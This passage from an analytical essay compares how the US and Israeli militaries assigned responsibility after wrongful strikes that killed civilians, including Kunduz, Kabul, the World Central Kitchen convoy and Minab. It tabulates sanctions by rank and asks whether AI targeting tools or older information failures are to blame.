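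The military took action against 16 people, one of them a general. It suspended one officer from command and sent him out of Afghanistan. Seven people received letters of reprimand, six received letters of counselling and two had to retrain. None faced a criminal trial. The military retrained its forces in Afghanistan on the rules for strikes and made condolence payments, typically $6,000 for a death. MSF thought the punishments were out of proportion to the loss of life and asked for an independent inquiry, which it never got.

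This is hard to fit into any one of the predictions. The military punished a general as well as junior people, but the sanctions were mild, and because Central Command removed the names, outsiders can't match each letter to what the person did. Devitt's complaint that nobody higher up answered for the systems behind the attack is partly right. Responsibility extended beyond the crew to the general, but the public never learned what he was punished for.

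### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Operators had watched a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the objects they took for explosives were probably water containers.

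The military defended the strike at first, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The New York Times then reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews and published its findings on 10 September. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, told reporters that the strike was a mistake and said, "I am fully responsible for this strike and this tragic outcome."

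McKenzie, the head of the command, personally took responsibility within 19 days, in front of people who could question him. That is the kind of accountability the claim of human approval implies, but no consequence followed. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike from outside the chain of command. He found errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. He also said that video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but that an operator could easily have missed it. He left discipline to commanders. McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command recommended no punishment for anyone, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed in December.

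McKenzie declared himself fully responsible and then helped decide that nobody should face a penalty. He may have been right about the people below him, since an honest mistake under the threat of a bombing is not misconduct. The Islamic State had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport three days before the strike. But if the process was at fault, as the Pentagon said, the commander in charge of it was the obvious person to face some consequence.

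After Kabul, Said recommended that someone in the strike cell be assigned to challenge the team's assumptions. In 2022, after further press investigations into civilian deaths, Austin approved a plan that put advisers on civilian harm in commands around the world and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. By the time of Minab, this programme had lost about nine-tenths of its work. The centre still exists because only Congress can close it, but Bryant, a former member of the programme, told ProPublica, "It has no mission or mandate or budget."

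### The World Central Kitchen convoy, April 2024

Late on 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another. The strikes killed seven aid workers: three Britons, an Australian, a Pole, a dual American-Canadian citizen and a Palestinian. The charity had agreed its route with the IDF, but the plan had not reached the people operating the drone. They thought they had seen a gunman and concluded that Hamas had taken over the convoy.

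The IDF published its findings four days later. It called the strike a grave mistake and said that officers had breached its procedures. It dismissed the major who ran fire support for the brigade responsible and the reserve colonel who was the brigade's chief of staff. It formally reprimanded the brigade's commander, the commander of the division above it and Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command. The charity's logos had not been visible in the dark, so the IDF also promised aid vehicle markings that a drone camera can see at night.

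Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the first prediction. The army identified five officers by post and announced each one's punishment. The heaviest penalties fell on the brigade whose officers had made the decision, and the general in charge of the whole front received a reprimand. Those punished included a colonel, so the blame did not fall only on junior officers. But the army investigated itself, although the charity wanted an independent inquiry. In four days, the army could hardly have examined whether its general rules for attacking vehicles in Gaza had made such a mistake likely. The general's reprimand was also a much lighter penalty than a major's dismissal.

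Most of the dead came from countries that Israel could not safely ignore. President Biden spoke to Prime Minister Netanyahu within days. Australia appointed a retired air chief marshal, Mark Binskin, to examine the Israeli response, and Israel let him see the drone footage. Palestinian families very rarely get a similar response when their relatives are killed.

### The outcomes by rank

| Strike | Who was identified | Who explained it | Who was sanctioned | What the institution changed |
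|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | The people involved, by role, with names removed | Campbell, then Votel | 16 people, including one general. No trials. | Retraining on the rules for strikes |
| Kabul, 2021 | McKenzie named himself. The strike team stayed anonymous. | McKenzie, then Said | Nobody | A civilian-harm programme, since mostly dismantled |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Five officers, by post | The IDF, within four days | A major and a colonel dismissed. The brigade commander and two generals reprimanded. | Promised night-visible markings for aid vehicles |
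| Minab, 2026 | Nobody | No official. Anonymous sources spoke to reporters. | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Nothing announced by late November |

The simplest version of the scapegoat argument predicts that only junior people will be punished, and none of the four armies' responses fits that prediction. Where there was punishment, those punished included at least one general, though the heavier penalties after the convoy strike went to lower ranks. This doesn't refute Elish, who is concerned with public blame as well as discipline, and who would point out that nobody in these cases was held responsible for the procurement or design of the systems the crews were using.

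The prediction that nobody will answer fits Minab so far. It fits Kabul only in part, because McKenzie explained the strike and took questions. That made him answerable in the sense used here, but no enforcement followed. Defenders of the claim can point to the convoy strike and, with more reservations, to Kunduz. Minab is harder for them to explain. If CNN's account is correct, senior officers approved targets despite a written warning, so finding somebody responsible should be easier there than in the other three cases.

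Officials' willingness to answer for a wrongful strike seems to depend more on who demands answers than on who approved the strike. They admitted a mistake within three days at Kunduz, where the victims worked for a famous international charity, and within four days of the convoy strike, when allied governments were demanding answers. In Kabul they admitted it only after the New York Times had published the evidence. The children of Minab were citizens of a country at war with the United States, whose government could not inspect American records and whose word few American politicians would take. This is roughly what one would expect if the claim of human approval binds officials only when somebody can hold them to it. But outside pressure has limits, since nobody was punished for the Kabul strike even after officials admitted the mistake.

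Four selected cases cannot show how often anyone answers for a wrongful strike. All four are famous, partly because someone investigated or objected loudly, so they probably make armed forces look more accountable than they usually are. The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq, which nobody explained to his family, is likely to be more typical. A fair estimate would need a list of all strikes known to have killed civilians over some period, with the outcome of each, and no army publishes one.

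The older cases also count against blaming the software. At Kunduz, one part of the military had the hospital's coordinates while another attacked it. In Gaza, the convoy's route was in an Israeli file that the drone crew never saw. At Minab, an analyst's note was in a tool that the target database could not read. Militaries were failing to share information internally before AI took any part in targeting, and better software might well fix some of that. Lewis told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its AI tools help unless it checks the results of operations that use them, and the same is true of operations without AI.

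Militaries also avoided consequences long before they had AI. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. As O'Connor notes, investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. The Navy disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the passengers' families to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.
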